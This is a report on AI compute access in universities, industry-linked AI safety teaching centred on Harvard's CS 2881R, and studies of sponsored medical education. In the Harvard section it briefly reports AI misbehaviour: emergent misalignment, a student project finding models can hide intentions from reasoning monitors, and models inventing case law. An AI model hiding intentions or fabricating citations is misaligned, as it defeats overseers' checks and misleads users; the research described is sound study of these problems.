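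Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics from 35 institutions in April 2024 about the computing power available to them. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time. About 85 per cent had no budget for renting compute from cloud companies, and 66 per cent rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The sample was small and recruited through social media and academic chat groups, so it may over-represent people with complaints.

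Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that a laboratory with four A100s, an older chip than the H100, could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in 18 days if it combined the best available ways of saving memory and time. With ordinary settings, training would take 41 days. The model's original developers had trained it in three days on 64 chips. Academics could therefore do more pre-training than many of them assumed if they knew these methods, which a course can teach. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same calculation gave 170 days, which is longer than a term.

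According to newer studies, researchers now routinely work with models that others built. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Academics led 4,851 of them and companies 1,425. Only 13.3 per cent of the papers dealt with pre-training, and Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular choice. The accepted papers used a median of four chips, the same number Khandelwal's respondents reported. That figure is probably low, because few papers report their hardware, and 46 per cent of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more chips than they published.

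*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. The median computing capability per paper rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, mainly through newer hardware. Only about 12 per cent of the 2025 papers that reported a chip count used more than eight chips. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing capability accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the reported total but received 27 to 32 per cent of the citations.

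That result reasonably answers the fear that only rich laboratories can do worthwhile AI research. It does less to answer worries about independence, because citation counts measure how much other researchers used a paper, not whether anyone outside a company could have checked the company's model. None of these studies looked at courses, but they suggest that a student who learns to fine-tune and test existing models is learning what most academic researchers in the field now do. Teaching pre-training prepares students for work done mostly in companies, or for scrutinising that work.

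Averages also hide large differences in computing power between universities. Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 chips, and the university is considering spending roughly $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal's team that the college had no cluster, only one computer with four RTX 3090s, a type of desktop chip.

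Four desktop chips can still be useful for teaching. The hypothetical class needs 1,200 chip-hours to train its tiny models, which four chips running day and night would supply in twelve and a half days. In 2024 these chips cost about $1,300 each, so the department could have bought all four for less than it would pay to rent high-end chips once. They are far slower than a B200, so the class would have to train even smaller models, but the department could use them again the next year.

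Access does decide which methods students learn in courses where they have no chips at all. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a study based on the views of people in universities, industry and government, describes students who meet machine learning only as formulas. One participant, having never used a GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) in a real setting, missed a deadline at work for building a trial AI system. Another blamed managers from outside computer science who did not see why the chips mattered.

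### Building a model or using one

At well-equipped universities, the choice of method depends more on what the teachers want. Modal sponsors the compute for Stanford's CS336, a course on building language models in which students write almost everything themselves. They start with the code that splits text into tokens, then build and train a minimal model. Later they make the training run across several chips, predict how performance will improve with scale, and turn raw web pages into training data. In the last assignment they train models to reason about mathematics, and safety training is optional. Students may ask a chatbot about general concepts but may not use it to solve the problems.

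Stanford told applicants that, even with a sponsor, it had to limit enrolment because of the compute the class requires. The sponsorship has also had a small effect on the course page, which lists five chip suppliers but praises only Modal's product, for making it simple to switch between a student's own computer and large experiments. RunPod and Nebius were cheaper. Still, the skills students learn on Modal work on any supplier's chips, and a company that rents out computers has little reason to care what students think of a particular AI model.

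Bardach and Murrah (2025) describe nearly the opposite course at Northwestern University in *Bridging the Skills Gap*. One of them taught the course and the other took it. For ten weeks, 28 students used AI coding tools to build a basic copy of the social network X. They started with Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft-owned GitHub, or another tool of their choice. The guest speakers included a product manager who worked on Copilot, a PhD student who studies AI and ethics, and a lawyer. Bardach and Murrah's account of how the course ran does not mention a sponsor.

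The students liked the course, and all but one of the 28 said it had made them more confident about using AI tools in real development. They had to explain each design decision in writing without AI, and several said they learned most where they had to think hard. On the university's own evaluation, which 17 students completed, they rated the intellectual challenge between "somewhat low" and "somewhat high", and one worried that the skills were already out of date. Three warned future students about things the course would not teach them, such as how AI models work.

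Northwestern's course teaches students where coding assistants tend to fail, while Stanford's teaches them enough to investigate why. Students in either course won't necessarily have tested a company's safety claims. Northwestern students could choose their own tools, which gave them some protection against learning one vendor's habits. Students at Howard or ANU may lack that protection because their courses rely on donated or partnership access to Claude. Stanford students are protected by their knowledge of how these tools are built.

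### Public computing in the United States

Universities that could supply their own compute and models would not need to worry about what donors prefer. The most direct American attempt is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that gives researchers and teachers free access to computing. Its pilot began in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it had reached about 900 research teams and educators by September 2026. By then the NSF had also awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR permanently.

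*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains the programme's separate application route for teaching. Any undergraduate or graduate course that involves AI can apply if its instructors and students are physically in the United States. The instructor writes a proposal of up to three pages that calculates what the class needs. The model application is for 150 students who each need twenty hours on at least half an A100 for a final project, a total of 3,000 hours. The invented class of sixty would need 1,200 hours at the same rate. Instructors have to plan ahead, because a decision can take three months and setting up accounts can take up to three more weeks.

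Five of the federally supported systems have 1,360 H100-generation chips between them, only slightly more than Harvard's Kempner Institute has for itself. Yet a national programme has to serve researchers as well as classes. Other federally supported systems have older chips. Small classes can also get free time through ACCESS, the NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers. Shared machines have mostly helped the universities that already had the most. Researchers at the leading research universities made up about 71 per cent of users of national computing resources between 2014 and 2023, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

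The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) depends on companies more than its name suggests. UIDP, which promotes cooperation between universities and industry, put the NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and companies' in-kind contributions at another $80 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic offer access to their models through the pilot. Nvidia's cloud service, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, three of the largest corporate contributors of computing, were "on pause" in January 2026.

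The companies also help decide who gets which resources. Outside reviewers judge the proposals, then a committee that includes a representative of every provider matches them to machines. Dahan and colleagues note that applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to be hidden from the other partners. A professor planning a class on the failings of Claude would have good reason to make that request.

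### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain has more public computing power in one place than the five American systems combined. Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, researchers can get up to 10,000 chip-hours on it or on Zenith, the Cambridge machine that replaced the older Dawn in October 2026. The full 10,000 would give sixty students more than 160 chip-hours each, eight times what the invented class needs for its tiny models.

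But the scheme is for research. Applicants have to fit one of four categories, from fundamental research to experimental development, and none is teaching. Assessors ask what is novel about the project, which is hard to answer for a course that should be roughly the same every year. They also ask how the project supports the government's industrial strategy or other policy priorities, so public compute frees a professor from a company's preferences but not from the government's.

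Students and their teachers have some small opportunities. The BriCS centre, which runs Isambard-AI, says that permanent academic staff at Bristol can apply for a much smaller allocation of their own. In July 2026 it also ran a one-day introductory workshop with the Alan Turing Institute, open to people from any British university. It had held the same workshop in March (BriCS, 2026).

More computing capacity may not make room for classes, because researchers and start-ups are already filling the machines. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports on an official evaluation that counted 414 projects from 43 British universities. The supercomputers met demand during the period evaluated, but the evaluators saw early signs that limited capacity was beginning to hold users back. The European Union's AI factories, which build services for AI developers around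 publicly funded supercomputers, give priority to start-ups and small companies, though academic researchers can apply.

Older chips may be easier to get for teaching, and a student training a tiny model for the first time does not need the newest ones. Six universities in northern England now jointly pay to run a shared computing system called Bede. Demand for its newest chips exceeds supply, but its V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, have spare capacity, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026).

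### Nonprofit clusters and fully open models

Nonprofit clusters are smaller and more selective. The CAIS cluster has 256 A100s and staff to support its users. It is free, but only for research on machine learning safety, and it does not offer places to classes. By September 2025 it was accepting new outside researchers only if they had a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy. The cluster has helped academics publish results unfavourable to AI companies, including the attacks on GPT-4 and Llama 2.

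Fully open models do more for teaching, since any number of courses can use one release. Their developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, has done this with its OLMo models. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, another fully open model, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A student can search OLMo's training data for the questions in a safety test to check whether they were used in training, which isn't possible with an API or open weights alone. Running these models costs no more than running any other open-weight model of the same size.

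Open models such as OLMo provide limited evidence about commercial AI. The leading closed models are considerably more capable, so a class that finds OLMo unable to help with a cyberattack still doesn't know whether Claude could. Open models are also only partly independent of industry. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute to build more of them, about half of it from Nvidia. But Nvidia sells chips for training models and benefits when more people train them, so a professor who uses OLMo to show how safety training can fail doesn't threaten its business.

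A department with chips and open models still needs someone to maintain them. NAIRR expects the instructor or a teaching assistant to be the main source of technical help for students. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) reports discussions among experts on AI teaching, who complained that students compete with researchers for time on university machines and that industry poaches the staff who run them. Some departments rely on a single person, or on a professor who does the work unpaid. A company's API avoids these problems, which may persuade an overworked lecturer to use it even when the alternatives are free.

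## What do students learn about AI safety from a teacher employed by an AI company?

The best-documented university AI course taught by a company employee is Harvard's CS 2881R, an AI safety course taught in autumn 2025 by Boaz Barak, who also works on alignment at OpenAI. He put most of the lectures on YouTube, and the schedule, student projects and university evaluation are public. Barak has been unusually open about his second job, so the course is probably a favourable example of teaching by company employees.

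The students were unusual too. The head teaching assistant, Roy Rinberg, reported in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form and about 70 took the course. Roughly half were experienced undergraduates and the rest were graduate students. Applicants had to spend part of the summer replicating a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in many other ways. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak offered to refund up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs. Those who got in already cared about AI safety, so it is hard to tell which of their later opinions came from the course.

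### What the course covered

In *Call for suggestions* (2025), Barak wanted about 80 per cent of the course to be technical and hoped to draw on aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. The eventual schedule had weeks on training methods, attacks on models, the rules companies write for their models, AI that helps build better AI, deception, economic effects, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. Later weeks dealt with military uses, surveillance and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. A teacher who wanted to protect his employer could easily have left out that last topic, given the lawsuits over ChatGPT and psychological harm.

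Barak's announcement named two themes, measurement and scale. For every safety problem and proposed solution, the class would ask whether it gets better or worse as models grow. This is a useful question for an engineer, but Barak also described AI systems as constantly growing in resources and abilities, as if this were inevitable. Companies choose to make their models bigger, and a different course might have spent a week on whether they should. Barak left other matters more open, and his list of possible questions included whether the goal of alignment is for AI to follow human instructions, to have good values, or something else.

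Students spent much of their working time on experiments. They reproduced a published safety result for a mini-project and then wrote a research paper, usually in groups of two to four. Barak reimbursed about $50 per group for the mini-project and up to $500 for the paper, although most groups needed much less. One student also thanked him for OpenAI credits.

Some of these projects were small independent checks on company research. Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) lists 19 projects, including a test of Anthropic's finding that a model can sometimes notice its own internal state. In this kind of experiment, researchers add a pattern of activations that stands for a concept while the model is running, then ask the model whether it detects anything and what it is. The students reproduced the effect in a small open-weight Llama model, which was right 20 per cent of the time, but the effect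 often disappeared when they changed the prompt. The model was better at judging the strength of the added pattern, with up to 70 per cent accuracy. These results give a reason to ask how far Anthropic's own result depends on the wording of its prompts, though they don't refute it, because Anthropic's claim was about much larger models whose internals students cannot access.

Another group had Llama models play Mafia, a party game in which players lie about their roles. The group concluded that companies cannot rely on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, because models can hide their intentions when they have a reason to. Bowen Baker of OpenAI was a guest in the week that covered such reasoning. Other students tested five language models on drafting legal complaints for people without a lawyer, and found that the models invented between 5 and more than 30 per cent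 of the case law they cited. None of the 19 projects examined how a company behaves, for example whether it had kept its published safety commitments.

Rinberg thought the projects showed what universities are good for. He wrote that many safety papers have the flavour of "we tried a thing and it worked", and that academics can find out when the thing stops working and what the papers leave out. This is the first thing independent reviewers need to do, and a course taught by an OpenAI employee was training people to do it.

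The technical training had limits. Several students wanted more problem sets or technical lectures, and one warned others not to expect to learn more machine learning. Ten of the 32 students who rated the course's difficulty called it easy or very easy. Barak had worried during the term that students might learn too little when the lectures became philosophical.

### Speakers and readings

Most of the outside speakers worked for AI companies. The schedule on Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) page names ten:

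| Employer | Guests | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ziad Reslan | Content policies |
| OpenAI | Ronnie Chatterji | Economic impacts |
| OpenAI | Bowen Baker, Leo Gao | Interpretability |
| Anthropic | Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr | Attacks on models, and security |
| Anthropic | Jack Lindsey | Interpretability |
| Google DeepMind | Neel Nanda | Interpretability |
| Redwood Research | Buck Shlegeris | Deception |
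| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | Deception |

Barak also listed Joel Becker of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a confirmed guest, and one student's comment suggests that somebody from METR spoke. Counting Becker, eight of the eleven guests came from companies that build leading models and three from independent safety groups. None came from a regulator, a trade union or a consumer group.

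Counting employers is a crude way to measure bias. Company researchers often disagree with each other, and sometimes with their employers, and students who hear from OpenAI and Anthropic in the same term can compare their methods. But the companies all want to keep building larger models and to avoid strict liability for the harm those models cause, so a speaker from Anthropic does little to balance one from OpenAI on those subjects.

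The weeks on content policies and economic impacts each had one listed guest, both from OpenAI. Reslan worked on product policy, so he could explain how a company decides what its chatbot may say, which few outsiders know in any detail. At least one student found his talk "eye-opening". Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, spoke about AI's effects on jobs and inequality and what governments might do about them. His account would have been useful to students too, but OpenAI has a large stake in how these questions are answered.

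Companies also wrote all five required readings for the lecture on training language models. One OpenAI paper described training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The other described "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it replies. Anthropic's paper explained how a model can judge answers against a written list of principles, which reduces the need for human raters. Two papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek covered training models to reason. The optional readings included a paper by Stanford researchers on direct preference optimisation, a simpler training method.

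Any lecturer would have assigned some of these papers, because the companies developed the methods. The readings for the weeks on deception and self-improving AI came mostly from academics and nonprofit researchers. In the training lecture, though, students learned each method from the people who invented it, and none of the five required papers was a critique.

Barak taught the course again in 2026, and the schedule included a session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 22 October. Students rarely get to question someone with that much power over the technology they are studying, but their teacher was one of his employees and might have found it awkward to press him on a weak answer. On the same day, the class had a guest lecture from Nathan Lambert on open models, a reasonable subject to pair with Altman's visit. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) began by asking who should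 control a technology that might become the most powerful tool people have ever built, and he contrasted open models with closed ones such as Claude and GPT.

### Barak's conflict of interest

Students could read about Barak's conflict of interest on the course website before they applied. He promised there that the class would discuss several companies' models, and he invited anyone uncomfortable with his job at OpenAI to contact him, the other teaching staff or the administration of Harvard's engineering school. He added that he would consider it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including for governments, nonprofits or OpenAI's competitors.

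The most useful part of the notice is the offer of a contact outside the course, since a student may not want to take a complaint about the professor to him directly. The notice does not mention the professor's pay, any shares he holds in OpenAI, or whether anyone at Harvard had reviewed the reading list.

A few weeks into the term, Barak wrote about the conflict on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One reader, Aaron Scher, was surprised that Barak found OpenAI speakers easier to get, because other AI safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field, often just by emailing them. Another reader, Ryan Kidd, offered to help. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed guests from outside OpenAI. He said that he had a better idea of who at OpenAI would suit the class, and that he wanted lectures to build on each other instead of having visitors give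 their "canned talks".

His explanation is plausible, since a lecturer knows his colleagues' work and they answer his messages. But Scher's suggestion would have taken a few emails, so the imbalance in speakers was probably one of the easier problems to fix.

A commenter on Rinberg's reflections raised a different objection, noting that OpenAI's alignment blog discusses developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better versions of itself. The commenter considered this extremely dangerous and feared that courses close to OpenAI would dismiss the danger. Someone replied that closeness to OpenAI was acceptable as long as the instructor made clear that working for a leading AI company is controversial and that many reasonable people think these companies are highly irresponsible. This person worried more that those most concerned about AI seldom get to teach such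 courses, because of who becomes a computer science professor.

The schedule partly addresses the first reader's concern. Barak gave a whole week to recursive self-improvement and assigned four readings on it, none by a company. But those readings are mostly forecasts of how fast AI might progress once it can do AI research, and the schedule lists no argument that companies should refuse to build such systems. A student could finish that week understanding the forecasts well without having practiced arguing for a ban.

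### What the students thought

Barak wrote that he would find out from the students how well he had handled the conflict. Harvard (2025) surveyed the students at the end of term, and 44 of 65 responded. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Of the 29 who rated their comfort in expressing views on controversial topics, 27 said they were comfortable.

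Barak's teaching was also popular. 29 students gave it an average rating of 4.55, and many praised the guests. One student praised his "candid perspective", and another enjoyed interacting with speakers from several research labs. Nobody complained in the published comments that he worked for OpenAI. But none of the evaluation questions covered his employment, although the course could add three of its own, and students who objected strongly to an OpenAI employee would probably not have applied.

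The sharpest criticism came from a student who wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student considered much of that work speculative and full of problems, and wanted far more open argument, with staff encouraging students to question the guests' research. The student attributed the lack of debate partly to the room, where people sat at group tables and could hardly see each other, and to the posting of nearly every class on YouTube. As an example, someone answering another question wrote that Barak kept mentioning critics of AI's effect on the climate, whom he partly disagreed with, but never held a class discussion about it.

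Several passages in the evaluation make the same complaints in almost the same words, so they may all come from one person. That person also seems to have found the course useful as a guide to how "the tech industry and adjacent labs" think about safety. The criticism does not seem to be one student's alone, though. In a separate survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, Rinberg found a "reasonably strong desire" for more time to challenge the guests and more encouragement to dispute contested claims. He used ChatGPT to summarise the answers and edited them only lightly, so it is not clear how many students felt this way.

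Posting the class recordings on YouTube may make students less willing to criticise a famous researcher's work, but it lets outsiders watch the lectures and judge for themselves whether Barak favoured OpenAI. Few professors with company jobs give outsiders that opportunity. Harvard let visiting speakers decline to be recorded, and the staff could also have left the last half hour of each class unrecorded for debate.

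The course seems to have influenced students' career plans. Eighteen of 32 students said it had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so", and only one reported no effect. The question did not cover what they now planned to do. In the comments, several said they wanted to work on AI safety, as Barak had hoped, but none named an employer. The responses therefore don't show whether students planned to join OpenAI or, for example, a government testing body.

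The comments on how students' views had changed are more revealing, but there are only about a dozen of them. One student now thought alignment was closely tied to capabilities, because the same methods can make models both better and safer. This is partly true, but it is also a comfortable belief for anyone who sells models. Another student had learned not to fear AI's rapid growth and thought that "the greatest fear and responsibility lies, as always, with the users", a safety norm that is very convenient for AI companies. But others had come to take misalignment more seriously, and one wanted to know how to prevent a "techno-feudalism" in which a few people hold all the power.

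Nobody asked these students for their views in September, so the evaluation cannot separate what they learned from what they already believed. Some students chose the course partly because they liked Barak's opinions. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote a summary of the first class, said one reason they enrolled was that he is "an industry expert in AI safety" with refreshing opinions. Siwek went on to help teach the 2026 course as a teaching fellow.

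### Safety courses elsewhere

Peter Henderson's seminar at Princeton, taught in spring 2025, covered many of the same subjects. According to Princeton's *COS 598A* (2025) page, the seminar also relied heavily on papers by OpenAI and Anthropic, including two of the five that Barak later required for his training lecture. But students could compare them with work on the flaws of these methods, such as a survey of the fundamental limits of training on human feedback and a paper showing that such training can teach a model to mislead people.

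Henderson made criticism part of the grade. In each debate, one student presented a paper, two defended it and two attacked it, like reviewers deciding whether a conference should accept it. The critics had to say which experiments were missing, not just call the evidence weak. Everyone else scored the paper before and after the debate. Each student took part in two debates, which made up 35 per cent of their marks. Before Barak's course began, someone had praised the format in reply to his call for suggestions. Harvard's students did not have to attack a paper, even if they were free to.

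The larger difference in content was in law and economics. Princeton had a week on concentration of power, liability and regulation, with readings on how courts could make AI developers pay for the harm they cause and on breaking up monopolies in AI. Harvard's schedule listed regulation, standards and audits, but had no session on liability or monopoly. In the week on economic effects, Princeton's students could debate a report by Anthropic alongside work by academic economists, including a paper on regulating technologies that could transform the economy. Harvard's students had a talk by OpenAI's chief economist.

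The contrast between the two courses has limits. Princeton's page does not mention a company post for Henderson, but it has no conflict-of-interest statement either, and academics in this field can have funding or consulting work that a course page leaves out. His course also had visitors from companies. Barak explained deliberative alignment, and Carlini, whom Harvard listed as an Anthropic employee that autumn, spoke about testing. Princeton's description included the question of how to keep AI systems "aligned with the intention of their builder", which favors the developer on a question that Barak had left open, though a later week covered whose values AI should follow.

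Other instructors have weaker ties to companies than Barak does. At the University of Pennsylvania, Kearns (2025) listed technology consulting and Amazon on his introductory slide for *Ethical Algorithm Design*. The course covers how to design algorithms that avoid various kinds of harm, and it meets the ethics requirement for several engineering degrees. Many students may therefore take it without any special interest in the subject, and they would be less prepared than Barak's students to notice a slant.

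Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, gave students in Yu-Xiang Wang's course on the safety of generative AI at the University of California, San Diego, access to Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, which partly supported their homework and projects. The course page, *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), thanks the company and adds that recognising sponsors does not influence grading, content or academic policies. This may well be true, though students have to trust the university on this. Supplying a fine-tuning service also gives the company less influence over the ideas taught than a lecturer has.

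Some courses put more emphasis on law and public services. Robert Pless's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) had sessions on product liability, research integrity and AI in American food assistance programmes. Students could approach its four large projects from a social, legal, scientific or computational angle. Such a course prepares students to advise a government about a benefits system, but it probably gives them less practice with the internals of language models than the Harvard or Princeton courses do.

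Harvard had alternatives, though not in computer science. Its law school offered a course on the law's role in regulating AI, according to Harvard Law Bulletin's *‘We don’t know what the risks are’* (2026), and another on the values, incentives and anxieties that drive the technology, described in Harvard Law Today's *Are you an AI idealist, alarmist, or skeptic?* (2026). A student who took either course alongside Barak's would have heard much of what his schedule lacked. But few students are likely to have time for both, and someone who only wants to know how to test a model would have no reason to take a law course.

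A fair test of whether a company employee's teaching makes students less critical would need two similar classes, only one of them taught by the employee. Princeton's before-and-after scores suggest an easy way to run it. At the start and end of term, both classes could score the same few papers, some by the company and some by its critics, without knowing who wrote them. If scores for the company's papers rose noticeably more in the employee's class, that would be evidence of an effect. No one seems to have tried this, and comparing syllabuses can show only which topics students encounter, not what they come to believe.

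### A different course or none

For most students, the realistic alternative to a company-taught safety course has been no safety course. As a rough guide, 83 of 955 AI-related syllabuses in the United States covered AI ethics (about 9 per cent), as did 75 of 3,395 computing syllabuses in India (about 2 per cent). AI ethics differs from AI safety, and teachers sometimes discuss topics that are not on the syllabus, but the gap is too large for this to explain it. Safety courses were rarer still until recently. *About This Course* (2024), the introduction to an early course on alignment, estimated that the course was only the fifth regular one on the subject at any major university, and that three of the other four were less than six months old.

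Barak's 2025 course was the first of its kind at Harvard, and about four times as many people filled out his interest form as he could teach. If he had decided that his job at OpenAI disqualified him, his students would most likely have had to wait for a similar course. They would have missed the research projects and the chance to question people who build these systems. A shortage of critical discussion seems a small drawback by comparison, at least for students who already knew the subject was contested.

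The argument is weaker at other universities, which can now build on existing material. Barak's lectures and notes are free, and the page for a mathematics course in Toronto lists them next to those of Roger Grosse and Cornell's Lionel Levine (Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*). A lecturer with no company ties can use the Harvard exercises and add Princeton's debates. Rinberg also thought a very similar course could work well without famous guests, the hardest part to copy.

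A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, replied to Rinberg's reflections by inviting faculty and graduate students at other research universities to run the seminar, and said the foundation might help with administrative costs. The foundation already had a grant programme for new courses. In 2023 it recommended $31,773 for Daniel Brown to develop a course on human-AI alignment at the University of Utah, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*. A Princeton philosophy seminar that year on longtermism, the view that the far future should matter greatly to what people do now, also had a grant from the foundation (*New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023)).

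These grants also favour subjects related to the funder's own work, particularly global catastrophic risks such as those from advanced AI and pandemics, according to Open Philanthropy's *Course Development Grants* page. A professor who wanted to teach about chatbots in welfare offices would probably find it harder to get a grant. But the foundation does not sell a model that the students will test. Utah's students also analysed papers by taking turns in different roles, which is a good way to make people challenge what they read.

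Money is probably not the main obstacle for a university that wants its own safety course. Rinberg wrote that the Harvard course depended on a great professor and on staff willing to put in a lot of time. One student thought he had done most of the work himself. Small grants can buy chips and pay assistants, but the university still has to find somebody who knows the field and doesn't work for an AI company.

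## Did company-funded teaching change what doctors and judges did later?

Nobody seems to have tracked the decisions that students of company-taught AI courses later made at work. Researchers have done something similar for doctors and judges, using pharmacy records and published court rulings to check whether people who attended sponsored courses later decided differently. The results mostly suggest a shift in the sponsor's favour, but some of the studies are weak and several found no effect.

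### Courses that drug companies paid for

Drug companies have long paid for many of the courses that American doctors take after they qualify. Bowman and Pearle (1988), in *Changes in Drug Prescribing Patterns Related to Commercial Company Funding*, surveyed 374 doctors at three such courses, each funded mainly by a different company. Two courses dealt with calcium channel blockers and one with beta blockers, both of which treat high blood pressure. Just before the course and again six months later, the doctors estimated how often they had prescribed the relevant drugs. Bowman and Pearle considered the competing drugs basically similar, so the doctors had little medical reason to change brands.

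*Using CME to Build Market Share* (2008), a psychiatrist's blog post on continuing medical education (CME), describes two courses after which the sponsor's drug gained market share. After a course sponsored by Pfizer, the maker of Procardia, that drug's share of the doctors' new prescriptions for calcium channel blockers rose from 47.9 to 53.5 per cent. After a course sponsored by the makers of Cardizem, a rival drug, Cardizem's share rose from 31.4 to 50.1 per cent and Procardia's fell to 29.3 per cent. Cardizem's share rose only slightly after Pfizer's course, which suggests that a general shift towards Cardizem among doctors does not explain its much larger gain after its own makers' course.

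The lecturers may have caused part of this. Bowman (1986), in *The Impact of Drug Company Funding*, had already analysed what they said at two sponsored courses. The sponsor's drug accounted for 31 per cent of drug mentions at one course and 60 per cent at the other. Lecturers were more likely to describe its effects as positive, and the few direct comparisons usually favoured it. The university had guidelines meant to prevent such bias.

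The prescribing study has serious weaknesses. The doctors had to remember what they had prescribed, and at the beta blocker course fewer than half returned the form either time. Bowman and Pearle could match each doctor's answers from before and after the course for only one of the three courses. They had no comparison group of doctors who took an unsponsored course on the same drugs. They also pointed out that sales representatives may have visited the doctors afterwards, in which case the course was only one part of a campaign.

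Cervero and He later reviewed the literature for the body that accredits these courses, whose rules had tightened since 1988. They concluded that there was no evidence for or against the claim that the courses were biased. The blogger accused them of picking out the least impressive results, but agreed that nobody had measured the prescriptions objectively. The blogger's position is more convincing, since a flawed study that points in one direction is still some evidence.

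Orlowski and Wateska avoided relying on memory by counting the drugs a hospital used. In *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992), they studied two drugs whose makers had taken doctors to all-expenses-paid symposia at resorts. Average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272 after its symposium, and use of the other rose from 34 to 87. Large hospitals elsewhere in the country showed no comparable change. Most of the doctors who went had believed that such trips would not alter their prescribing. The study cannot separate the effect of the lectures from the effect of the free trip.

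A small survey in Ethiopia suggests that gifts may matter more than teaching. Of the 83 doctors in *Influence of Medical Representatives on Prescribing Practices in Mekelle, Northern Ethiopia*, 20 had attended company-sponsored training. Fourteen of those 20 reported that representatives influenced their prescribing, compared with 26 of the other 63. After the analysis adjusted for gifts and workplace, this difference could easily have been due to chance, while gifts were still strongly associated with reported influence. With only 20 doctors in the trained group, the survey could have missed a moderate effect of training.

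### Doctors who trained under restrictions

In 1992 McMaster University in Canada began to restrict contact between drug company representatives and its internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. McCormick and colleagues (2001) surveyed these doctors a few years after their training, along with doctors from the University of Toronto, which had no such policy. The doctors trained under the policy were less likely than the Toronto doctors to find representatives' information useful, and had somewhat less contact with representatives. But about 88 per cent of the doctors in every group still met representatives in their offices.

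Only 25 of the doctors had trained under the policy. They also differed from 17 who had trained at McMaster just before it, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The survey did not cover prescribing. In another group of internists, Ferguson and colleagues found that those whose programmes had restricted contact with representatives were no less likely to see them later and accept free samples.

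Prescription records allow a better test. King, Essick and colleagues, in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (2013), studied 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug companies by 2004. For three new psychiatric drugs, none of them a breakthrough, they compared prescriptions by doctors who had graduated under the policy with those by earlier graduates of the same schools. They made the same comparison at 20 schools that had adopted a policy only in 2008, too late to affect any of these doctors. If prescribing changed more at the 14 schools than at the other 20, the difference could plausibly be due to the policy.

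Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, made up 5.9 per cent of stimulant prescriptions by doctors who had trained under a policy and 7.4 per cent of those by their predecessors. At the comparison schools, the share rose from 8.3 to 9.1 per cent. The policy therefore seems to have lowered the share by about 2.3 percentage points. After adjusting for the doctor's specialty, the patient's insurance and other factors, King and colleagues estimated that the policy cut the odds of choosing lisdexamfetamine by 56 per cent, with a plausible range of 12 to 78 per cent. The estimated cut in the odds for paliperidone, an antipsychotic, was 75 per cent, but only 102 doctors in the study had prescribed it.

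Doctors who had trained under a policy restricting gifts were no less likely to prescribe desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. Their estimated odds of prescribing it were higher, although this could easily be chance. For the other two drugs, King and colleagues could not tell whether the gift rules or any teaching that came with them had made the difference. But many of the schools had restricted gifts because of state laws or military rules, which makes it less likely that these schools simply had more sceptical students. The effect was also larger for doctors who had spent longer under a policy.

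*Effects of Conflict-of-Interest Policies in Psychiatry Residency on Antidepressant Prescribing* (Epstein, Asch and Barry, 2013) compares the prescribing of 1,652 psychiatrists from 162 training programmes. About half finished in 2001, before the programmes had adopted policies on company contact, and half in 2008. The 2008 graduates prescribed the most heavily promoted antidepressants less often than the 2001 graduates, whatever their programme's policy. The difference was 4.3 percentage points larger for graduates of the strictest programmes than for those of the most lenient. The 2001 graduates prescribed these drugs at similar rates whichever programme they had attended. But the 2008 graduates were in their first year of practice, and the gap might have closed as they gained experience.

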